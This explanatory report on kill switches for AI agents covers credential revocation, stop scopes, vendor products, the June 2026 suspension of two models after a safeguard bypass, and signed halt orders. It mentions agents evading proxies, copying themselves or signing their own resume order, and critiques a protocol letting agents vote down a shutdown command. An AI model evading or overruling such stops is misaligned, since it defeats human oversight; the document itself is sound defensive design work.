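*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) makes this cascade the centre of what it calls a legal kill switch. The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Each participating organisation runs a component that checks an agent's authority before every act. To revoke an agent, its home system sends a notice to the component governing that agent, and every credential derived from the agent's authority becomes invalid, including those of its sub-agents. The notice then goes to the components at other organisations.

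An organisation that doesn't receive the notice accepts the credential until it expires, as it would an ordinary token. AULA also records when the legal revocation occurred and when the agent's activity stopped, so the company can measure the gap afterwards.

| | Blycha and colleagues | Sharif | Larsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | research paper | individual Internet-Draft, August 2026 | individual Internet-Draft, April 2026 |
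| Way a revocation spreads | notices pushed to each checking component | notices pushed to subscribers, plus a status list that services consult | revocation "within seconds", without periodic list checks |
| Credential lifetime | set for each agent in its legal documents | three months in the sample credential | 30 days recommended, 90 at most |
| Treatment of sub-agents | revocation invalidates all derived credentials | signed chain back to the first grant | no more permissions than the parent |

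AULA and the two drafts are not standards. Individuals submitted both drafts, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, has endorsed neither. The OAuth documents on revocation and introspection, by contrast, went through the IETF's consensus process. Blycha and colleagues leave AULA's exact message formats to future work and list a threat model and empirical validation among their open questions.

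AULA has the clearest rule for sub-agents, but it can delay revocation. If a contract between two companies provides for a notice period or time to remedy a breach, revocation takes effect only after that period ends. The delay may be fair in a commercial dispute, but an emergency stop would need an exemption.

Sharif's design depends on services looking up an agent's status. He also wants services to be able to verify an agent offline, but a service that did only that would accept his sample credential for up to three months after it was revoked. He puts a revocation check in the gate that screens each request but requires it only at the highest of his five trust levels.

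Larsson's draft bars a child agent from doing anything its parent may not do. Taken literally, this means that revoking a parent would also stop its descendants, since a revoked parent may do nothing. But he describes the certificate issuer applying the rule when it approves a new agent, and a check at that point would not affect sub-agents that already exist. An agent told to terminate gets up to five minutes to finish its tasks and then revokes its own certificate, so in an emergency stop someone else would have to revoke it.

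### What revocation misses

A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. If a developer once pasted an API key with no expiry date into a test script, and the key is on nobody's list, an agent that finds the script could still act after the company had revoked every token on its lists.

In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of security chiefs, an average of 26% reported that they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% that they couldn't identify or stop a rogue AI system at all. Okta sells identity-management software, and the figures are self-reported. If respondents counted only the time until someone cancels the credential, an agent with a locally checked token would keep its access until that token expires.

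Revocation also has no effect at a service that doesn't check who is calling. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif is promoting a remedy, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Many of those servers may offer only harmless public data, but one that can send email or run commands needs another barrier in front of it.

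Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that AULA also can't prevent someone from copying an openly available model onto hardware that no participant governs. Participating services would refuse the copy because it has no registered credential, but other services would treat it as they would have without AULA.

Revocation also leaves a legal gap. Blycha and colleagues explain that it ends an agent's actual authority, but that under common law a company that has presented the agent as authorised may remain bound to a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The company could therefore owe money on an order that the agent placed after the revocation.

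Finally, revocation doesn't stop payments already in the queue. The queue holds five minutes of instructions, or up to 1,200 payments if every call is a payment. With a 30-second cache, the revoked agents could add at most 120 more. A way to freeze the queue could then prevent far more payments than an even shorter cache.

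## Choosing the scope and reaching a safe state

Freezing the payment queue to stop one faulty agent also stops everything else in it, which may include instructions from 39 sound agents and wages that a clerk submitted by hand. Someone therefore has to choose how much to stop and then deal with whatever the stop leaves half done.

### From one request to a whole provider

The possible scopes run from a single tool call to every model a provider offers:

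| Scope | At the payment company | What the stop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | one payment instruction | an identifier for each call, and a point where the call waits |
| Session | one agent's run through a batch of invoices | a session identifier on every call, including those of sub-agents |
| Agent | every run of one of the 40 agents | an identity that no other agent shares |
| Group | the 4 agents on one host, or all 40 | a list of members that stays current as agents start and end |
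| Account | everything the company runs with one provider or gateway | a customer identifier on all its traffic |
| Model | every customer's use of one model | control over every place that serves the model |
| All models of a provider | every agent, at any company, that depends on that provider | the same control for every model, including copies that cloud companies serve |

The levels are not strictly nested. An account contains many agents, but one model serves many accounts and one agent may use several models. Withdrawing a model therefore interrupts some of the work of every customer who uses it, but agents can continue on another model.

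To stop a session or an agent, an enforcement point has to recognise which calls belong to it. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a stop call that ends one run of a hosted agent. The operator must supply both the agent's name and the session's identifier, so someone who has spotted a wrong payment but can't trace it to a session can't use the stop call.

Sub-agents need to inherit an identifier from the agent that started them. Suppose a payment agent is working in session 17 and its harness attaches that number to every call. Each sub-agent gets its own number but also keeps the 17, as does any sub-agent it starts. If an operator puts session 17 on a stop list, a gateway that checks each call against the list will refuse calls from all of them. Calls from a sub-agent that carries only a new number would still go through. Kelly, whose company sells a stop of this kind, says that an operator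 who halts a parent while its children keep running has only "orphaned" the work. The harness or the gateway should attach the numbers, because an agent that labels its own calls could leave one out.

An operator also needs a register of running agents that lists each one's owner, host, model, credentials and parent. Without it, nobody can turn "all the payment agents" into a list that a gateway can enforce. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to build such a register and divide their agents into small local groups, IT Brew reports. Some products build part of the register automatically. According to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*, CrowdStrike's software lists the AI agents it finds on Windows and macOS computers, including agents that nobody approved. The payment company runs its agents on Linux, so it would have to ask whether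 the software covers them.

A "kill switch" may consist of several controls. Okta's requires an administrator to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens. Other agents that get tokens from the same server then can't renew theirs either. MintMCP, which sells a gateway for tool calls, offers one switch for a whole organisation. According to MintMCP's *Operational controls*, the switch immediately rejects every tool call through the gateway, whether from an agent or a person. Administrators can still log in and turn the gateway back on.

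In machine safety, a stop button's span of control is the part of the machinery it covers. Under ISO 13850, this is normally the whole machine. The standard allows smaller spans where stopping all linked machines would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. People must then be able to tell which area each button covers, and a stop in one area must not raise the risk in another. At the payment company, the label on a "stop payments" button should show whether it covers sub-agents and the queue. If someone stops only the agents that match invoices against deliveries, the payment agents must not start paying unmatched invoices.

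### What commercial kill switches cover

Three vendors launched kill switch products in 2026. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, and CrowdStrike and JetStream Security each sell an AI Kill Switch. The table lists the vendors' claims from MuleSoft's announcements, DQ Channels' coverage of the CrowdStrike launch, and Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*.

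| | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike | JetStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | a request, a session, an agent instance or a tenant (a customer's whole account) | a running agent; for the block on relaunching, a host or group of hosts | a single agent |
| Method | model proxies refuse the agent's traffic, and other agents refuse its requests | stops the agent at a gateway, blocks its relaunch and cuts its access to the company network | revokes the agent's own access rights |
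| Record | tamper-evident record of who stopped what, at what scope and when | audit trail of each step | timestamped record of every action |

MuleSoft's stop feature blocks an agent at model proxies, which are gateways between agents and models. According to MuleSoft's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and the customer has to apply it to each proxy they want to protect. An agent could keep working through a proxy that someone forgot. MuleSoft's announcement, however, describes a stop that blocks the agent at every proxy at once.

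According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company also claims that its order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That can be true only of traffic that passes through the proxies. An agent with a direct connection to a model provider would bypass them, and a command already running could continue without the model. MuleSoft also relies on each agent having a verified identity, so it can't single out an unenrolled agent in the same way.

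MuleSoft's Restore command is supposed to return an agent to its exact state before the stop, with no manual repair of data. This is plausible for the agent's own memory and permissions, but its surroundings will have changed. If a clerk pays an urgent invoice by hand during the stop, the restored agent may still list that invoice as unpaid.

Reports differ on where CrowdStrike's product can stop an agent. The company said that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. DQ Channels reports that the product stops the agent at the gateway, and that termination on the computer itself is "planned next". When CrowdStrike launched the surrounding product, Falcon Guardian, in September 2026, its AI Gateway was in pre-beta and due for general release the following quarter, SiliconANGLE reported. Until CrowdStrike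 adds termination on the computer, a script that an agent has already started could presumably keep running there, though without access to the company network.

JetStream works by revoking one agent's credentials, so it is subject to the delays of revocation. Its promise to leave everything else running also depends on its having a complete map of who holds which access.

None of these announcements and launch reports cites an independent test. MuleSoft advises customers to try stopping and restoring an agent outside production first, which would at least show whether the stop works in their own set-up.

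Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time, and proving afterwards what it did. Vendors have begun to address this, including MuleSoft, which sells a detector whose alerts identify the agent, the scope and the trigger. But a precise stop depends on an accurate alert, and the available detection figures are modest. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in the company's own simulated attacks, and detected only 8 of the 40 attacks consistently across all trials.

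### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, an order that covered some users led to a stop for all users. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

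The two sides, both interested parties, disagree about how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests.

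At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive, so this account of its terms comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

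Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On July 1, 19 days after the order, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services and planned to restore it on the big cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

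In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By the company's figures, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A stop on individual requests, which hadn't existed in that form on June 12, thus replaced the stop on two whole models.

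The stop applied to everyone because Anthropic had no way to identify users by nationality. Location would not have worked, since a foreign national may live in Boston and an American in Berlin. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to limit the effect of a future order, but Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking passports on that scale would be a serious intrusion. Mythos 5 probably came back first partly because its users were a short list of known organisations.

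Users had no time to prepare for the stop, which cut off Britain "without any warning", according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. Restricting a model before its release disrupts much less. On June 26 the government allowed OpenAI to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complained that such a process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, but the restriction interrupted no existing work because nobody had yet built anything on the model.

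If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, stopping two models by name was too broad, because it halted a large amount of unrelated work, and too narrow, because it left the same technique usable elsewhere. If Sacks is right, Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get from other models, and a worldwide interruption may have been justified.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the task half-finished. Suppose a payment agent handles each invoice in three steps: it marks the invoice "in progress", sends the payment instruction, and marks the invoice "paid". If it stops between the second and third steps, the invoice looks unpaid although the money is on its way. When someone restarts the agent, it may pay again.

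Databases protect against part of this. A program can group several changes into a transaction, and if the program stops before completing it, the database undoes them all. But a transaction in the company's own database can't undo an instruction that a separate payment service has accepted. Two other techniques help here. The agent can attach a unique key to each payment so that the payment service ignores repeated instructions. The designer can also prepare a compensating action for each step, such as a recall for a payment or a credit note for an order.

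A stop can also leave locks behind. The "in progress" mark keeps two agents from working on the same invoice, but if the agent that set it never returns, the invoice may sit untouched for weeks. Designers often let such locks expire. If the stop only froze the agent, however, a second agent can take over the invoice after the lock expires, and the first can then resume as if it still held the lock. A number that increases each time an agent takes the lock solves this, provided that the payment service rejects instructions carrying an old number.

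A stop also doesn't cancel instructions already queued in other systems, such as payments. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem look over while connected services continue to process them, so the business has to find out whether each payment is pending, completed or can still be stopped.

A safe state is one in which neither the halted system nor its unfinished work does further harm. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but Perez observes that the rules rarely specify what counts as one. For the payment company, a usable definition might be that no agent can submit instructions, nothing from an agent leaves the queue, every open invoice has a known status, and a person can pay whatever is urgent. Switching off an agent that monitors a building's fire alarms isn't safe unless a person or another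 system takes over the monitoring.

### When to cut and when to let work finish

MuleSoft's product offers a hard stop, which ends traffic to an agent at once, and a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish first. They closely resemble machine safety's stop categories 0 (immediate stop) and 1 (controlled stop).

The choice between a soft stop and a hard stop depends on how much harm the agents can do while they finish, compared with the harm of leaving work undone. Suppose each of 40 payment agents needs 20 seconds, or two more calls, to complete its current invoice. A soft stop then allows 80 more calls. If only one agent is faulty, two of those calls may be wrong. A hard stop would prevent those two calls but leave up to 40 invoices for staff to sort out by hand, so the soft stop may well do less harm. But if an attacker has taken over all 40 agents, the soft stop gives the attacker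 80 calls.

The operator can also combine them, cutting off the faulty agent at once and letting the other 39 finish.

An abrupt halt is most dangerous when leaving a task half-finished is worse than either completing it or never starting it. An agent moving customer records may have deleted the old copy before the new one is complete. An agent installing new software on a controller may leave it unable to start. A trading program that has bought shares but not yet made the offsetting sale is exposed to price changes. In such cases an ordered halt is worth the extra seconds, preferably with a separate program finishing or reversing the work. It should always have a deadline, after which the hard stop follows.

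Waiting for an agent to reach a safe state before stopping it makes no sense when each further action is irreversible, such as when it is copying confidential files to an outside server. The same applies when an agent is attacking another company's systems or might use the delay to start copies of itself.

### The payments already in the queue

Suppose an operator stops all 40 agents at exactly 9:00, when the queue holds its full five minutes of instructions, or 1,200 payments. Unless the stop also reaches the queue, all 1,200 payments will still go out. An instruction issued at 8:56 will go out at 9:01, and one issued a second before the stop will go out just before 9:05.

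| Queue frozen at | Payments made after 9:00 | Payments held |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 9:01 | 240 | 960 |
| 9:03 | 720 | 480 |
| 9:05 or later | 1,200 | 0 |

The operator should freeze the queue before stopping the agents. If the freeze takes effect at 9:00 and the agents keep running until 9:02, they add 480 instructions to the queue but no money moves. Stopping the agents at 9:00 and freezing the queue at 9:02 lets 480 payments out.

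Freezing the whole queue also holds back the wages. To avoid this, each instruction must identify the agent that sent it, so that the payment service can hold some instructions and pay others. The company must also arrange the freeze beforehand, because the queue belongs to the payment service. If an agent restarts while its earlier instructions are still frozen, it may submit the same invoices again, and releasing the queue would pay them twice unless each instruction carries a key unique to its invoice.

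### The precedent in automated trading

Financial regulators already have a rule for stopping software that has pending instructions in another organization's system. Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it connects to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks or clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

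The phrase "any or all" makes the scope of the stop adjustable, and the duty to identify the source of each order makes it possible to stop only the orders from one source. The rule applies to the orders as well as the program that sent them. Under an equivalent rule, a payment company would have to be able to cancel either one agent's queued payments or all queued payments.

However, the rule covers only orders still waiting on an exchange, because a firm can't cancel a trade that has already happened. The Knight Capital case shows how many trades can execute before anyone finds what to stop.

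On August 1, 2012, trading software with no AI in it at Knight, a large US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. On that server, customers' orders set off an old function that Knight no longer used. The function kept sending orders to the market because it didn't register that the customers' orders had already been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

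Staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't locate the fault. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers then began to malfunction like the eighth. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that the system kept sending orders while they searched for the source.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. Cancelling only unexecuted orders would have done little, because so many of Knight's orders became trades almost at once. The firm needed to block new orders. Blocking the whole system early would have interrupted its customers but left far smaller positions to close. Article 15 of the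 EU regulation partly covers this by requiring that the trading system be disabled automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

### Narrow or wide

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain the choice of scope to policymakers in *AI Kill Switches*, a short explainer published on November 12 (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). It describes possible stops at several levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the networks it acts through. At each level, a stop can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or the links between many. Broader actions may cause more collateral disruption.

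Feldgoise and colleagues also match the scope of a stop to the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to restrict that user's access. If an agent has escaped from a test without its owner's knowledge, several broader stops may be needed together, coordinated among the organisations that control them. They advise identifying the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident, and then working out who controls it, how to reach them and how to verify that it worked.

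This is sensible advice, but it is hard to judge what "will halt the incident" in the first minutes, when people know least. Knight's staff, for example, chose a narrow repair and applied it to the wrong servers.

A narrow stop may also miss copies of a system or leave it able to continue elsewhere. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness that loses access to one model can switch to another provider's, and that a harness is small enough to run almost anywhere. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That follows if the aim is to end every copy of a harness, but a payment service can prevent wrong payments by refusing them, even while copies keep running elsewhere.

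Wide stops harm people who have nothing to do with the incident. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money to diversify. A stop at a data centre can have even wider effects. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, warns that it may affect unrelated customers and critical services, and could create new risks in trading and settlement.

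The payment company can at least estimate the harm from stopping too few agents and from stopping too many. Suppose one of its 40 agents is paying the wrong suppliers and the staff need 30 minutes to find out which. If they leave all 40 running, or first stop the wrong one, the faulty agent makes 180 more calls in that time. If they stop all 40, the 39 sound agents fall behind by 7,020 calls. Stopping all 40 is better when a wrong payment costs more than 39 times as much as delaying a correct one by half an hour. Suppliers commonly wait weeks for their money, so a half-hour delay costs very little, but the company may never recover a payment to a fraudster. It should therefore stop all 40 and release the sound agents as it clears them.

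For a hospital whose agents route emergency calls, the same calculation could favor a narrower stop, since a half-hour delay may kill someone. The better course there is to stop only the suspected agents and pass their calls to human dispatchers, then widen the stop if the errors continue.

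## The signed halt order

A signature on a halt order lets the payment service check who issued the order and whether anyone altered it on the way. Someone has to stand next to a machine to press its stop button, but an order to stop 40 payment agents usually arrives over a network. If the service obeyed every message it received, anyone able to reach it could shut down the company's payments, and an attacker or one of the agents could undo a genuine stop.

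### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly that message. If one character of the message changes, the check fails.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash-chained log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

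### The fields of the order

The order below is an example, since no settled format exists. One of the payment company's five key holders sends it at 9:00, after seeing payments go to unknown suppliers.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | H-17 | lets a release specify which halt it lifts |
| Issuer | key holder 3, security team | determines which public key and which limits apply |
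| Scope | all payment agents, their sub-agents and their queued payments | determines which actions to refuse |
| Effect | refuse new actions at once; hold queued payments | separates a hard stop from a soft one |
| Time | 09:00:00 | helps investigators later |
| Sequence number | 6 (holder 3's sixth order) | exposes repeated and missing orders |
| Reason | payments to unknown suppliers | helps whoever has to decide on the release |
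| Expiry | none | keeps the halt in force |
| Signature | computed over all the fields above | exposes forgery and alteration |

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), the Internet-Draft that defines AIGCSEP, gives examples of a stop command with all of these fields except the identifier and the sequence number. The timestamps in its examples are precise only to the minute, so an enforcement point that received a halt and a release issued in the same minute couldn't determine which was issued later.

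A halt order's scope should name a group of agents rather than list its members, because a list drawn up at 9:00 would miss an agent that the scheduler starts at 9:01.

Howlett defines three effects for the order. "Suspend" pauses an agent until the same or a higher authority resumes it. "Terminate" ends the session and voids unsettled payments, but the operator may restart the agent, so it is close to a session stop. "Halt" stops everything at once and blocks new agents within the scope until a signed resume arrives. Only "halt" clearly meets the definition of an emergency stop, but Howlett's mandatory requirements cover only "suspend" and "terminate". A test of "halt" appears only in his checklist for the highest level of compliance.

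A signature covers exact bytes, so if two programs write the same halt order with different spacing or with the fields in a different sequence, a signature made for one version fails on the other. Both programs therefore convert the order to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before they sign or check it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) uses a published canonical form for JSON, a common data format, that sorts the fields by name and removes unnecessary spaces. That draft covers receipts that record decisions on agents' tool calls, but the same method works for a halt order.

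### How an enforcement point checks it

On receiving the order, the payment service would go through these steps:

1. Look up the issuer's public key in its own stored list.
2. Convert the order to canonical form and verify the signature. If the check fails, reject the order and alert a person.
3. Check that the issuer has authority over the scope.
4. Check whether it has already accepted an order with this sequence number from this issuer. If so, ignore the repeat.
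5. Store the halt where it will survive a restart.
6. Compare every requested action, and every queued payment, with the stored halts, and refuse or hold whatever matches.
7. Write a record of the order, the result of each check and the time at which refusals began.

The first step matters because a forger can include their own public key in the order, and the forged signature will match it. Farley therefore forbids relying on a key that comes inside the signed message unless an independent source vouches for it.

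For step 3, the service needs an explicit record of who may stop what. Howlett arranges authorities in a hierarchy, and an issuer may stop only what lies beneath it. But in one of his examples the US Federal Trade Commission, at `/gov/us/federal/ftc`, halts a company at `/org/acme_ai`. The company's path is not beneath the commission's, so a program that only compared the paths would reject the order.

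An issuer may also order a halt of agents outside their authority. Suppose an employee with authority over the 4 agents on one host orders a halt of all 40. Rejecting the whole order would leave the faulty agent running, so it is safer to stop the 4 and report that the other 36 need an order from someone with authority over them.

In the fourth step, the service accepts any unused number because networks sometimes deliver messages out of order. A simpler rule, accepting only numbers higher than the last, would reject a delayed number 6 that arrived after number 7. The numbers also let the service detect missing orders. If it receives number 8 without number 7, it can request number 7.

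### Why a halt lasts and a release lapses

If a halt expired, the agents would resume without anyone deciding that they should. A 48-hour halt issued on a Friday evening would end on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone had looked at the fault. An attacker who wanted the agents running again would only have to wait. Howlett's "terminate" and "halt" examples have no expiry, but his example of a precautionary suspension lapses after an hour and three-quarters, so it is a timed pause rather than an emergency stop, though it may still be useful.

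A release gives permission to act, based on what the signers knew when they signed. If a release signed on Monday reaches the payment service on Thursday, the facts may have changed. *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) applies this reasoning to human approvals of commands to industrial equipment. It calls such an approval "evidence of a decision taken at a moment, not a standing token" and requires it to expire.

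The expiry limits only how long an enforcement point may accept the release. Once the enforcement point has applied it, the agents stay released. An enforcement point that was offline until the release expired keeps refusing the agents' actions until it receives a new release, which delays the agents' work but is the safer error.

Expiry also depends on a correct clock, which someone with administrator rights may be able to set back. A halt doesn't have this weakness if the enforcement point never rejects one for being old. Farley recommends rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when someone presents them as proof of a current authorisation. That rule would be dangerous for halts, because a service reconnecting after two days offline would reject an order still in force.

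Replay means resending a copy of a genuine old order. Suppose three holders sign a release of H-17 at 11:00, valid until 11:15, and the agents resume. At 14:00 another holder issues a new halt, H-18, and an attacker who copied the 11:00 release resends it. The signatures are still genuine because the attacker has changed nothing, but the release has expired and applies only to H-17, so H-18 stays in force. The attacker could also resend the old halt to try to stop the agents without a stolen key, but the service ignores it because it has already accepted holder 3's number 6.

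All this requires the service to keep its record of past orders through a restart. Morrison and Whiteside make this point about single-use approvals. If the enforcement point keeps its list of used approvals only in working memory, an attacker can reuse one after every power cut. They also require a single enforcement point for each piece of equipment, because separate ones would have no reliable record of what the others had already accepted. Unlike these approvals, a release has to work once at each of the payment service, the gateway and the 10 hosts, so each can keep its own record.

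### One key to stop, three to release

The company lets any one of its five key holders issue a halt but requires three signatures for a release. Suppose each holder is available with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All five are unavailable with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so someone can issue a halt with probability 0.99999. The probability that at least three are available is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

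The same calculation applies to theft. If each key is stolen independently with probability 0.01, a thief has at least one with probability 0.049 and at least three with probability about 0.00001.

| Signatures required | Probability that enough holders are available | Probability that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.00098 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.00001 |
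| 4 | 0.919 | 0.00000005 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.0000000001 |

With three signatures required, the company fails to assemble enough holders about once in 117 attempts. That failure rate is tolerable for a release, because the agents stay stopped and the company can try again an hour later. A failed halt would be much worse, because the agents would keep making 240 calls a minute in the meantime.

These figures assume that outages and key thefts affect each holder independently. If all five holders sign in through the same system, and that system is down 1% of the time, a halt fails about once in 100 attempts instead of once in 100,000. If all five keys are in one password vault that a thief opens with probability 0.01, a forged release becomes about a thousand times more likely. The holders should keep their keys on separate devices, preferably in different places. *counter-sign* (2026), another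 Internet-Draft, lets human approvers sign with a passkey whose private key never leaves their device.

The agents must not have access to any of these keys. In Howlett's example of a precautionary suspension, the owner's order is signed with a session token key, although he assigns that type of key to the running AI process. If the agent can sign as its owner, it might be able to sign its own resume order.

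Howlett protects the most powerful keys most heavily, which makes them slow to use. The root key of a hierarchy authorises top-level stops, but its holders must store it offline and get several people to approve each use. This slow process suits a release much better than a halt. A root authority could avoid the delay by giving certain people separate keys that can only authorise stops.

If three of the five holders lose their keys, nobody can release the agents until the company installs new ones. The procedure for installing keys has to be at least as strict as the one for a release, or an attacker could install three keys of their own and sign a release with them.

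### What a forged halt costs

At the payment company, a forged halt of all 40 agents that lasts half an hour delays 7,200 calls. If the halt comes at night and the holders need 12 hours to collect three signatures, it delays 172,800 calls. Until the company identifies and cancels the stolen key, the attacker can issue another halt after every release. After several false alarms, staff may also begin to sign releases without looking closely, which could be the attacker's real aim.

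The damage depends on what the agents do. Late payments are mostly a nuisance, but stopping an agent that screens payments for fraud may allow a theft. A forged order against a model provider could interrupt work at thousands of companies. The genuine government order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 from its users for 19 days, which gives an idea of the scale.

Suppose the probabilities above apply to one year, in which the company has one genuine emergency. Requiring two signatures for a halt instead of one lowers the chance of a forged halt from 0.049 to about 0.001, but raises the chance that nobody can issue the genuine halt from 0.00001 to 0.00046. On those numbers alone, one signature is better only if a missed stop does more than about 107 times as much harm as a forged one. A second signature also takes time in every genuine emergency. If the first holder needs five minutes to reach another,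 the 40 agents make 1,200 more calls, and this delay probably matters more than the small chance that nobody answers.

The company could also require more signatures as the scope of a halt grows. Under the *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), a regional authority can shut down a single agent with its own signed command, but stopping a whole fleet requires signatures from several regions.

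Aylward's second protection is harder to defend. In his two highest risk tiers, agents that receive a validly signed but anomalous command, such as one to shut down a hospital, may vote on it. If more than 75% vote to reject it, the agents ignore the command, limit themselves to pre-approved safe operations and alert a board of human reviewers. This could prevent a disaster if someone had taken over the authority. But it also lets the agents overrule the order meant to stop them, and agents that share a fault may well vote the same way. The design would fail ISO 13850, under which nothing may override an emergency stop. A second group of human signers would protect against a corrupt authority without letting the agents overrule a stop.

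### When authentication blocks a genuine stop

Every check that can reject a forged halt order can also reject a real one. A holder may have left the key at home, or the enforcement point may have an outdated list of public keys. The canonical form can also cause a real order to be rejected. Reviewers of earlier revisions of Farley's draft found contradictory instructions about which bytes to sign. The current revision still allows two receipt layouts with different signing rules, and a program that applies the wrong rule rejects correctly signed receipts. This error spoils an audit, but the same error in checking a halt order would leave the agents running.

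Morrison and Whiteside raise a similar objection to another draft on industrial control, which would reject a safety-critical command if the sending agent's trust level was too low. They argue that such a check disables the safety function exactly when the identity system is having problems. In their own design, the plant's safety systems, including emergency shutdown, must work even if every network and identity service is unreachable.

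The best reply to the objection is to keep an unauthenticated local stop alongside the signed one. A remote order needs a signature because it could come from anywhere. A person in the server room has already got past the locks, and a stop button lets them do little that they couldn't do by pulling out cables. The payment company could put a button in its accounts office that closes its own gateway to the payment service. The button should affect only that gateway, and restarting afterwards should still need the normal release.

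A local stop helps less when the agents run in a cloud company's data centre, because nobody from the payment company is at the machine. The button then has to act on something the payment company controls, such as the gateway.

The enforcement point also needs a rule for when its signature checker breaks. In Morrison and Whiteside's design, the enforcement point refuses any command whose authority it can't evaluate. That rule makes sense for a command to open a valve, but for halt orders it would mean rejecting every genuine one until someone repaired the checker. Failing closed should instead mean blocking the agents' actions. The enforcement point could test its checker every few seconds on a sample order with a known signature and block the agents if the test fails. If the checker works and an order's signature is wrong, the enforcement point should reject the order and alert someone,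 because otherwise anyone could stop the agents by sending an invalid order.

### What the log proves

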